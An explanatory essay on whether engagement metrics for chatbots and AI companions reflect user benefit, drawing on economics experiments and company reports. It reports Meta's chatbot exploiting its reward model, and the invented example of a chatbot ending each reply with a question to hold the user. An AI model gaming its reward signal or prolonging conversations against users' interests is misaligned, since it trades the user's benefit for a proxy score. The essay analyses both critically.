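# Engagement optimisation in consumer AI products: does time spent track user benefit?

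## What counts as engagement with an AI product, and what counts as benefit?

Engagement optimisation means changing a product so that people use it more often or for longer. Makers of social networks and games have done this for years, and some makers of chatbots, AI assistants and AI companions (chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character) now do the same. Engagement here means any use of a product that a company can observe, such as minutes spent, messages sent, sessions or days active. User benefit means what a person gains from that use, according to either their own considered judgement or a measurable outcome.

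Suppose two people each spend 40 minutes with the same chatbot one evening. Priya has just been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. By the end, she can explain to her husband what the condition is and why her doctor prescribed a blood thinner. Tom opened the app to ask how long to boil an egg. The chatbot told him, then asked whether he cooked often. It ended every later reply with another question, and he kept answering until he noticed the time. Both sent 20 messages, so a log of minutes and messages would show the same usage for each.

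### The usual measures

Suppose Priya, Tom and three others first tried this chatbot in May, and the company looks at what the five did in June. A session is one continuous stretch of use.

| User | Days active in June | Sessions | Minutes | Messages sent | Returned the day after first visit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 30 | 300 | 240 | Yes |
| Ben | 13 | 18 | 620 | 920 | Yes |
| Priya | 1 | 1 | 40 | 20 | No |
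| Tom | 1 | 1 | 40 | 20 | No |
| Ella | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Monthly active users (MAU), the people who used the product at least once in the month, number four. Daily active users (DAU) are those who used it on a given day. The five people have 45 active days between them, an average of 1.5 daily users over 30 days. Companies often use DAU divided by MAU, here 0.375, as a rough sign of habit. Average session length is 20 minutes (1,000 minutes over 50 sessions). Messages per active user average 300 (1,200 messages over four users), but the median is only 130 because Ben alone sent more than three quarters of the messages. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. It is 40% (two out of five) for the next day (D1) and 80% (four out of five) for the following month.

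Meta uses two summary figures. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company trained the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they define engagement breadth and engagement depth as

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}Y_{i,d},\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group and $D$ is the set of days. $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ was active on day $d$ and 0 otherwise. $S_i$ is that user's total use over the period, and $A_i$ is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Breadth is the share of the group active on an average day, which is 0.30 for the five users. Depth is the average total use among users who used the product at least once. Nie and colleagues describe $S_i$ only as an aggregate measure of engagement. If it is measured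 in minutes, depth in the example is 250 minutes.

Depth can rise when a light user leaves. If Tom had stayed away in June, depth would have risen from 250 minutes to 320, although nobody would have used the product for longer. Breadth would have fallen from 0.300 to 0.293. A team that watched only depth could count the loss of its lightest users as a success, which is a good reason to report the two together.

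The public mostly sees cruder numbers, such as weekly active users. The technology analyst Evans argues in *AI metrics* that this is a weak measure, because something a person uses only once a week is not changing their life. Using a product more often than that seems a fair test of habit, but as a test of benefit it would miss Priya, who visited once in the month and may have gained more than Ana did in thirty visits.

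### A/B tests, proxies and targets

Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change raises engagement. They randomly assign some users to a changed version of the product and keep others on the current one, then compare how the two groups behave. At Meta, Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of traffic and measured the results over seven days. They report the result as a lift, the percentage by which the test group's average exceeds the control group's, so 275 minutes against 250 is a lift of 10%. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change.

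Random assignment makes an A/B test strong evidence about cause and effect, but only for the outcome the company chose to record. Seven days of usage data, such as minutes and messages, can't show what people learned or whether they will later be glad of the time they spent. A company could measure these with the same method by quizzing people afterwards or surveying them a month later.

Minutes of use are an attractive measure because they are easy to collect, and they serve as a proxy for something harder to measure. In December 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that weekly active users were a proxy metric, by which he meant a proxy for revenue, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026).

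A measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, a pattern economists know as Goodhart's law. Good answers bring users back, so at first a chatbot with better answers may also get more use. But once a team keeps every change that raises use, it keeps the closing question that held Tom at his phone as well as the better answers. The more changes the team tries, the more it will find that raise use without helping users.

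Meta once improved a chatbot's scores on a proxy for engagement without improving engagement itself. Its engineers could not train the chatbot directly on engagement, so they built reward models, which score replies, and trained the chatbot to earn high scores. For the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. This win rate had usually been between 50% and 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, it was only 43.7%. When the new version was released to users, engagement breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot to produce replies the reward model could not score reliably. They capped the win rate at 65%, and engagement rose again in the next three versions.

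This is a single failed version, and the diagnosis comes from the engineers themselves. But it shows how a proxy failure can be detected, because Meta could compare the first measurement with a second one, actual use. Actual use is itself only a proxy for benefit, and these tests judged success mainly by increases in breadth and depth, so they would not have revealed a gap between use and benefit.

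### Four kinds of benefit

One benefit a company could measure instead is lasting knowledge or skill. In Priya's case, it could check whether she can still explain her condition a month later without using the app. Her feeling that an explanation was clear is weaker evidence, since people can follow an argument while reading it and be unable to reconstruct it afterwards.

A finished task is another kind of benefit, and lasting knowledge may not matter to it. Someone who wants a letter to a landlord needs a letter that works, and has no reason to care whether they could now write one unaided. Time spent counts against this kind of benefit, because getting the same letter in five minutes is better than getting it in forty. A student's essay is a harder case, because a chatbot can finish the task but remove the learning that was the reason for setting it.

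Well-being is how well a person's life is going overall, including mood, loneliness, sleep and relationships. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires repeated over weeks. A single pleasant conversation is weak evidence of well-being, and a conversation that helps someone face a hard decision may be unpleasant throughout.

The last kind of benefit is enjoyment. The main theories of welfare, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, can all count an hour of role-play with a chatbot as a benefit. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, so they count all of the hour's pleasure as benefit. On desire theories, people benefit when they get what they want, and many people want to play. Objective-list theories include several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and, usually, pleasure. Jeremy Bentham ranked the children's game of push-pin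 level with poetry if it gave as much pleasure. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, which lowers the value of push-pin but still gives it some value.

Robert Nozick made a well-known objection to treating enjoyment as the only good. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and thought most would refuse to spend their lives in it because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had. The objection has some force for AI companions, whose users may enjoy affection that the companion doesn't feel. But it still allows that enjoyment is one good among others. Whether Tom's 40 minutes were a waste therefore depends partly on whether he enjoyed them, which the log also doesn't record.

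### Judgement now and judgement a week later

Tom might give one answer at the time and another the following week. An economist who trusts revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want, would take his continued typing as evidence that he wanted to go on. Tom, tired the next morning, might say he had wanted to go to bed. The later judgment can also be more favourable, as when a student is annoyed with a tutor that refuses to hand over the answer but is grateful to it after the exam.

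Later judgements usually rest on more information, because the impulse has passed and some of the consequences are known. By then Priya may have seen a cardiologist, who can tell her whether the chatbot got the facts right. But people also forget small pleasures, and some feel guilty about leisure that did them no harm. If the chatbot's explanation was wrong and nobody has corrected it, Priya will be as satisfied a week later as she was that evening. Someone therefore has to check the outcome when the benefit is knowledge or finished work. For enjoyment, the person's own report is close to the best evidence there is.

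### Feeds, chatbots and agents

Much of the argument about engagement developed around social media feeds, and it needs changes before it applies to AI products. A feed picks the next item from existing posts and videos, and often plays it before the user has asked for anything. With an ordinary chatbot, the user starts each turn by typing or speaking, so continuing takes a little effort. Unlike watch time on a video, the user's words also often reveal what they came for.

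A chatbot, by contrast, writes each reply for one person, so it has no fixed stock of content to run out of. It can match an explanation to what the user already knows, or end with a question based on what they just said. The user also doesn't control everything that happens in a turn. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta's characters can try to enliven a conversation by adding an image that nobody requested.

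Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, further weaken the link between time spent and benefit. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as working on ongoing jobs, such as monitoring household expenses, without waiting for a prompt. A user might benefit a lot from such a product while rarely opening it. Evans recalls a precedent in web search, where Google aimed to get people off its site quickly while everyone else thought that was bad.

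Companies sometimes publish the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that their models process, but this is not much more helpful than measuring users' time. Evans compares publishing token counts to reporting bandwidth growth in 1996, since the total rises whether there are more users, longer outputs or agents that use more tokens.

### How many people use these products

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly active users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, Faisal reported. It had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly active users, according to figures published on 28 October 2026 by Alphabet, Google's parent company. It had 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

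The two totals are not comparable because a monthly count includes people who didn't use the product in a given week. ChatGPT's monthly figure must therefore be at least 1.2 billion, and Gemini's weekly figure is probably below its monthly one. The public numbers for companion apps are even vaguer. Nie and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Character.ai, Chai, Talkie.ai and Replika have "millions of users", but gave no count for any of them.

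The number of users can also exceed the number of people. In a footnote to their 2025 study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person can appear several times. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents, and no proof of deliberate manipulation. Double counting also distorts other measures. If Ben's phone and laptop each registered as a user, the invented product would have five monthly users instead of four, and messages per user would drop from 300 to 240.

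Public data on how intensively people use chatbots are limited. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports that in 2025 ChatGPT's more than 700 million weekly users exchanged over 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. That average could reflect moderate use by many people or very heavy use by a few. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet told investors of "significantly higher engagement per user" but gave no number. Rijo notes that the company's results for the third quarter of 2026 gave no figure for daily use of Gemini.

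Outside firms try to fill the gap with estimates. Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of prompts to seven assistants in the United States fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo points out that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or a margin of error. Even a perfect estimate of market share would not show what users got from their prompts.

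The companies can see far more. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard carried out using OpenAI's own data. But even the company's records lack some of what matters. Evans observes that when a user asks a question and does not ask again, the answer may have been right, wrong but believed, or so poor that the user gave up and went to Google.

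## Why might time spent be evidence of benefit?

A person who spends an hour with a chatbot could have spent it sleeping, working or seeing friends, so they appear to value the chatbot at least as much as the best of those alternatives. Ana, for example, opened the invented chatbot on all 30 days of June, though she could have stopped on any day. This inference is revealed preference applied to time, and it is the main reason to treat usage figures as evidence of benefit.

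Ana's use is better evidence of benefit than Tom's. People can misjudge a new product, but by the twentieth visit Ana had a good idea of what she would get, and she kept coming back. She could also have used a different product. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed Americans who use generative AI and found that they used 2.6 different products on average. Someone can tell a survey that an app is useful without giving anything up, but Ana gave up ten minutes of her day for each visit. To justify calling those minutes wasted, an outsider would need to know something about her life that she doesn't.

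Even if people choose well, a small increase in time spent is weak evidence that they benefit much more. They stop when the next minute is worth no more than whatever they would do instead. The last minute of a session is therefore worth almost no more than the alternative, and the gain comes from the earlier ones. If a redesign lengthens Ana's average visit from ten minutes to eleven without improving the first ten, revealed preference gives little reason to think she gained much.

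### Turning hours into dollars

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow estimated the value of those earlier minutes in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006). They wanted to measure the consumer surplus from the internet, the value users got beyond what they paid. Prices were little help, because in 2004 Americans gave the internet about 10% of their leisure time but only about 0.2% of their spending. Goolsbee and Klenow therefore treated time as the main cost and valued each hour at the user's wage.

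Hours alone don't settle the surplus. Ana used the chatbot for five hours in June. Suppose an hour of her time is worth $20, so the month cost her $100 in time. Suppose also that her use falls by about $\varepsilon$% whenever the cost of her time rises by 1%. If an hour costs her $w$ dollars, the hours she chooses and her monthly surplus are

$$h(w)=5\left(\frac{w}{20}\right)^{-\varepsilon},\qquad \text{surplus}=\int_{20}^{\infty}h(w)\,dw=\frac{100}{\varepsilon-1}\quad(\varepsilon>1)$$

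The integral adds up how much more than $20 each of her hours is worth to her.

| Response to cost ($\varepsilon$) | Hours if her time cost $40 an hour | Surplus for June |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.1 | $400 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | $200 |
| 2 | 1.25 | $100 |
| 3 | 0.6 | $50 |

Ana's log would show five hours in every row. If she would still use the chatbot for two hours at double the cost, some of her hours must be worth a great deal to her. If she would nearly give it up at that cost, she must have something else to do that is almost as good. The surplus in the first row is eight times the surplus in the last, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1.

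Goolsbee and Klenow estimated this response by comparing people with different wages. High earners forgo more income for each hour online, so they should spend less of their leisure there, and the size of the gap indicates how strongly use responds to the income forgone. From this they calculated a surplus of around 2% of full income (which includes the value of people's time as well as their money), or several thousand dollars per user. But high earners differ from low earners in more than their wages. If they also like the internet more, they will cut their hours by less than the value of their time alone would predict, and the method will overstate the surplus.

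Similar reasoning gives an awkward result for anyone who measures benefit by minutes spent in ChatGPT. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT already differ from the rest, so the researchers predicted adoption from browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used the share of each household's browsing that went to sites offering things ChatGPT could later do. Adoption increased leisure browsing but didn't change the total time spent on productive tasks such as job searches and study, including any time in ChatGPT itself.

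Blank and colleagues couldn't see what people got done in those hours. They inferred it from the shift towards leisure, using a model in which productive tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient. The exact range is doubtful because the estimated rise in leisure browsing, more than fourfold, is hard to take literally, and the records leave out phones. But if the direction is correct, much of the benefit of ChatGPT took the form of time on other websites, and its maker's usage figures would not include that time.

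### What people would want in return for giving AI up

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured AI's value in money instead of time by asking 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount traces a demand curve, and the area under it is the average valuation, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year.

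Estimates of the consumer surplus from AI have risen quickly. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with roughly $7 billion in American revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The figure for July 2025 was $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the surplus over time, gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

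The $124.50 average is a poor guide to the typical user. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while about 12% refused even $500. Those 12% account for about $60 of the average. The calculation caps every valuation at $500, so the true average could be higher.

Frequency of use predicted people's valuations better than anything else in the survey, including use at work and a paid subscription. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. This supports the idea that use tracks value, at least when comparing one person with another. But it doesn't show that getting the same person to use AI more often would make it worth more to them, since people who find it valuable will use it often anyway.

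Nobody in the survey gave anything up, and people's answers to hypothetical offers can differ from what they would do with real money. Even the payment people would really demand might not measure benefit, since a smoker might also want a large payment to go a month without cigarettes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate isn't a full account of welfare and leaves out possible effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise.

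### What heavy users of Copilot do

Usage logs can also show what people use a product for. Microsoft's Semantic Telemetry Project uses language models to label conversations with Copilot by topic, difficulty and the user's apparent expertise. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* describes a random sample of 45,000 anonymous users of Copilot in Bing (formerly Bing Chat) from May 2024. Light users had one active session a week, medium users two or three, and heavy users four or more. Heavy users did the most professional work and had the most complex tasks, often in programming. Light users more often looked up facts, much as they would with a search engine.

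People may well return to a tool because it helps them with hard work, but Microsoft inferred that benefit and did not measure it. The complexity label describes how demanding a task would be for someone without AI, so it would be the same whether Copilot's code worked or failed. Even the satisfaction scores came from a language model rather than from users. The model rated conversations against a 20-question rubric.

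By those scores, experts were satisfied only when the AI's expertise matched their own, and novices were the least satisfied group whatever the AI's level. The share of novices' conversations that counted as complex nevertheless rose from 36% in January 2024 to 67% in August, which Microsoft attributes to novices learning and adapting quickly. That may be right, but the expertise label refers to the topic of a conversation, so a novice who mastered a topic would stop counting as a novice in it. The rise could also come from new users with harder problems, or from people handing over work that they still couldn't do themselves.

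Heavy users may have differed from light users before either group opened Copilot. A programmer, for example, has complex problems to bring to it from the first day. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and found that ChatGPT was especially common among the younger and less experienced. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work. If young programmers use a chatbot more than older managers and also finish more code, the comparison is very weak evidence of what the chatbot did for either group.

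### How much use people would rather avoid

Revealed preference also assumes that people do what they would choose for themselves on reflection. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this assumption on social media in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

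Allcott and colleagues let a random group set daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up $4.20, on average, for three weeks' access to the tool, which they would have had no reason to do if they were content with all the time they spent on their apps.

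In a separate random assignment, some participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, as one would expect of a habit.

Allcott and colleagues put the two results into a model in which people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance, and each day's use increases the next day's demand. When they removed the self-control problem from the model, use fell by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because overuse also builds habits that increase later use. The 31% depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade, and the volunteers were not typical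 of American adults. Reweighting the sample to better match the US population made the effect larger.

So most of the use remained, and overuse needn't mean that people are worse off overall. In a policy brief on the same experiment, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the annual surplus from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Individuals also differed widely from the average, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

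The brief distinguishes between two kinds of feature. Some are so enjoyable that people planning ahead would allow themselves more time with the product. Others lead people to spend time that they would have blocked in advance if they could. Both raise minutes of use, so both will score well in an A/B test that records only minutes.

### Products that users wish did not exist

A person with perfect self-control can still use a product that leaves them worse off. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen, using an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Some of the students' choices could lead to real payments. The researchers first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram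 users $47, so by the usual measure both apps were worth a good deal to them.

The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. TikTok users would now pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the reversal with two measures of surplus. Let $u(1,X)$ be what a free app is worth to a user when a share $X$ of other people use it, and let $u(0,X)$ be the value of staying off it. Set the value of a world in which nobody uses it to zero. Then

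$$\text{individual surplus}=u(1,X)-u(0,X),\qquad \text{surplus from the app's existence}=u(1,X)$$

Using TikTok is worth $55 to the average student user when others on campus use it, but they are $24 worse off than if nobody there did. Being the only one without it would therefore leave them $79 worse off than on a campus without TikTok. They keep using it, and their minutes look just like those of somebody who is glad the app exists.

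The exact share of people in this position is uncertain. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students thought there was about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research, reports that when asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, well below the 60% who would pay to switch it off on campus. Just 5% of respondents wanted to live without map apps, and the existence of those apps had a large positive value, which makes it less likely that the students simply disliked technology.

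### Does the same hold for AI?

Both experiments concern social media, so their numbers can't be applied to chatbots. A chatbot that answers questions has no feed that continues by itself, and a student who stops using ChatGPT doesn't lose track of what friends are doing. The self-control result seems more likely to apply to AI companions, which people use for company and entertainment, than to a tool used to fix a spreadsheet.

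Competition could create a trap even without a social network. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager. The amount rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20% worse on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effects, and 57% of them said they would prefer a world in which no students could use it, compared with 44% of the other parents. But they were willing to pay just as much. The experiment measured parents' demand, not how much their children would use the subscription. Still, it is a case where people buy an AI product partly because they are afraid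 of being left behind.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when people stop using AI. They recruited 625 ChatGPT users willing to go without AI assistants for $40 a week, and randomly assigned about half to abstain for two weeks and the rest for one day. Most used ChatGPT chiefly for productivity. Those who abstained for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the researchers detected no difference in how long the two groups spent working. The change in loneliness did not vary with how many minutes a day people had used AI before the study.

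These users had wanted money to give up AI, but two weeks without it did them no obvious harm. Their valuations may still be right, because Zhao and colleagues recorded how long people worked, not how much they finished. The study also excluded anyone who would have wanted more than $40 a week, which probably removed many of the people who get the most from AI.

The revealed preference argument is strongest when someone like Ana deliberately returns to a tool for a job whose results she can check, and has other tools available. It is much weaker for minutes that a company adds by changing the design. Offering chatbot users the kind of limits that Allcott and colleagues tested would help separate these two kinds of use, because people who set a limit in advance show which part of their use they would rather do without.

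## How can use rise while benefit falls?

Temptation and failure can both lengthen a session without making it more useful. A tempted user carries on after getting what they came for, as Tom did once he knew how long to boil his egg. When a product fails, the user carries on because they are still trying to get it. Someone whose chatbot gives them a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work will usually send more messages than someone whose first formula works.

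### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model temptation by splitting the user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The user moves through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers determine how the session goes:

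- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- $q$, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self is still interested. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- $p$, the moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

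The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and gains $v-W$ from each. It then wants to stop, but can do so only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. There is a chance $p$ of at least one unwanted item, $p^2$ of at least two, and so on, which adds up to $p/(1-p)$ unwanted items on average. Each of them costs the user $W$. Expected session length and expected utility are therefore

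$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad E[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self foresees all this. If $E[S]$ would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both length and utility are zero.

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1 ($v=2$, $W=1$).

| Span $q$ | Moreishness $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
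| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Sessions of ten items have both the lowest and the highest utility in the table. Their utility to the user is 0 when half the items are unwanted and 10 when the user wanted them all.

An A/B test on session length can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a company starts with $q=0.8$ and $p=0.5$ and tests two redesigns, each of which lengthens sessions from six items to nine, a 50% lift. The first raises moreishness ($p$) to 0.8, and utility falls from 4 to 1. The second raises the span ($q$) to 0.875, and utility rises from 4 to 7. Even the full distribution of session lengths isn't enough to determine whether utility rose or fell, because swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves that distribution unchanged as long as the user still visits.

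The test can also miss an improvement. The formula for session length doesn't contain $v$, so if better content raised the value of each item from 2 to 3, a user with $q=0.8$ and $p=0$ would gain twice as much from a session of the same length.

This can happen even when a company isn't greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the company wants its users to be as well off as possible but can observe only their behaviour. It lengthens sessions because it takes length as a sign of what users want. A company that sold subscriptions and no advertising could make the same mistake.

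### Why the longest sessions can be worth nothing

When moreishness is the only thing a company can change, maximising engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. To see why, take any level of moreishness at which the user still gains something. A slightly higher level would lengthen the session, because $p/(1-p)$ always rises with $p$. If the increase is small enough, the user would still gain something and would still visit. So no level that leaves the user with a gain can produce the longest sessions. These come at the point where the gain runs out:

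$$\frac{v-W}{1-q}=\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

With the numbers in the table, that point is $p=5/6$. At $p=0.84$ expected utility is −0.25, so the user stays away and session length drops from ten items to none. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

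The things that make an item hard to resist may also make it better for the user. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that $v=2+p$, and keep $q=0.8$ and $W=1$. Utility now climbs from 5 at $p=0$ to a peak of about 6.5 at $p=0.55$, where sessions last 6.2 items. It then falls to 5 at $p=0.8$ and to zero at about $p=0.905$, where sessions reach their maximum of 14.5 items. Longer sessions therefore go with higher utility up to the peak and lower utility after it. A company that checked early on would be right to find that longer sessions meant happier users, but it could be badly wrong to assume that the pattern would continue.

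Engagement is also a good target throughout for some products. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it comes close to maximising utility if no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and every item is worth between 1.95 and 2.05. If the best session for the user has five items and is worth about 5, maximising engagement instead reduces that value by at most about 0.6. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and moreish content of low value to potato chips.

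The same design change can therefore help users of one product and annoy users of another. Suppose one item in ten becomes a screen suggesting a break, which tempts nobody, has no value and doesn't satisfy the user's interest. If the content is very moreish ($p=0.8$, $q=0.8$, $v=2$), sessions shorten from 9 items to 8.1 and utility rises from 1 to about 1.9. If it isn't moreish at all ($p=0$), the breaks only delay the user, so sessions lengthen from 5 items to 5.6, counting the break screens, and utility falls from 5 to 4.4.

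### What a company can learn from a return visit

In the model, people open the app whenever they expect not to lose by it. From a return visit, the company can infer that the user's expected utility isn't negative, but not how large it is. Someone who gains 5 from each session and someone who gains nothing will both come back. The company also can't conclude from Ana's 30 visits in June that she wanted every minute of them.

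Return visits are more informative across a whole population, because people have different things to do with their time. Suppose half the users have an alternative worth 1 per item and the other half have one worth 1.5, with $v=2$ and $q=0.8$. At $p=0.5$ both groups visit, gaining 4 and 1 per session respectively. If the company raises $p$ to 0.8, the group with the better alternative would lose 3.5 per session, so they stay away. The remaining users' sessions lengthen from six items to nine. In Meta's terms, depth rises by 50% and breadth falls by half. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching for this pattern.

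However, the warning can come late. If everyone's alternative were worth 1, nobody would leave until $p$ passed 5/6, by which time the product would be worth almost nothing to any of them. Some visits also happen without the reflective self choosing them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a video embedded on another site, which people come across without choosing to visit the platform that hosts it. Such a visit doesn't show that the user expected to gain.

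Leaving an app does not always make people better off. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which items people choose, rather than how long they stay, and allows for activities outside the app to be tempting too. A student putting off exam revision would gain most from an app too dull to keep them, but someone who would otherwise scroll through bad news elsewhere may be better off if the app tempts them to stay and then shows them something worthwhile.

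For the same reason, offering only the most valuable items may not help. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

### When failure looks like engagement

Sessions can get longer while the user benefits less, even if the impulsive self plays no part. Suppose $p=0$, $W=1$ and a product offers five items worth 3 each. The user gains 10. If the product offers ten items worth 1.5 each, the session is twice as long and the user gains only 5. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They prove that whenever the most engaging content in their model is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish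 or have both a longer span and a lower value per item. A chatbot that spread an answer over ten replies when five would do would be an example of the second case.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports a more extreme case, in which a bug in an experiment caused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to show some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again because they hadn't found what they wanted. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant by comparison with the results.

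Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. The bug greatly increased both queries and revenue in the short term. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a company that trusted those short-term figures would deliberately make its search results worse.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

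$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

An A/B test can't measure a change in the number of users, because the company sets the size of each group. A session here ends after 30 minutes without activity. A good search engine should increase sessions per user, since satisfied people use it for more of their questions. It should generally reduce queries per session, because people need fewer attempts to get an answer.

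Combining these effects can hide the harm. Suppose people normally make ten visits a month with two queries each, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results cut visits to 9.5 but raise queries per visit to 2.4, the total rises 14% to 22.8, even though people are visiting less often.

Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure Bing used to judge its experiments. They wanted fewer queries per session only when the user finished the task, because a low number can also mean that people gave up. This is harder to measure than the number of queries alone. They would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began.

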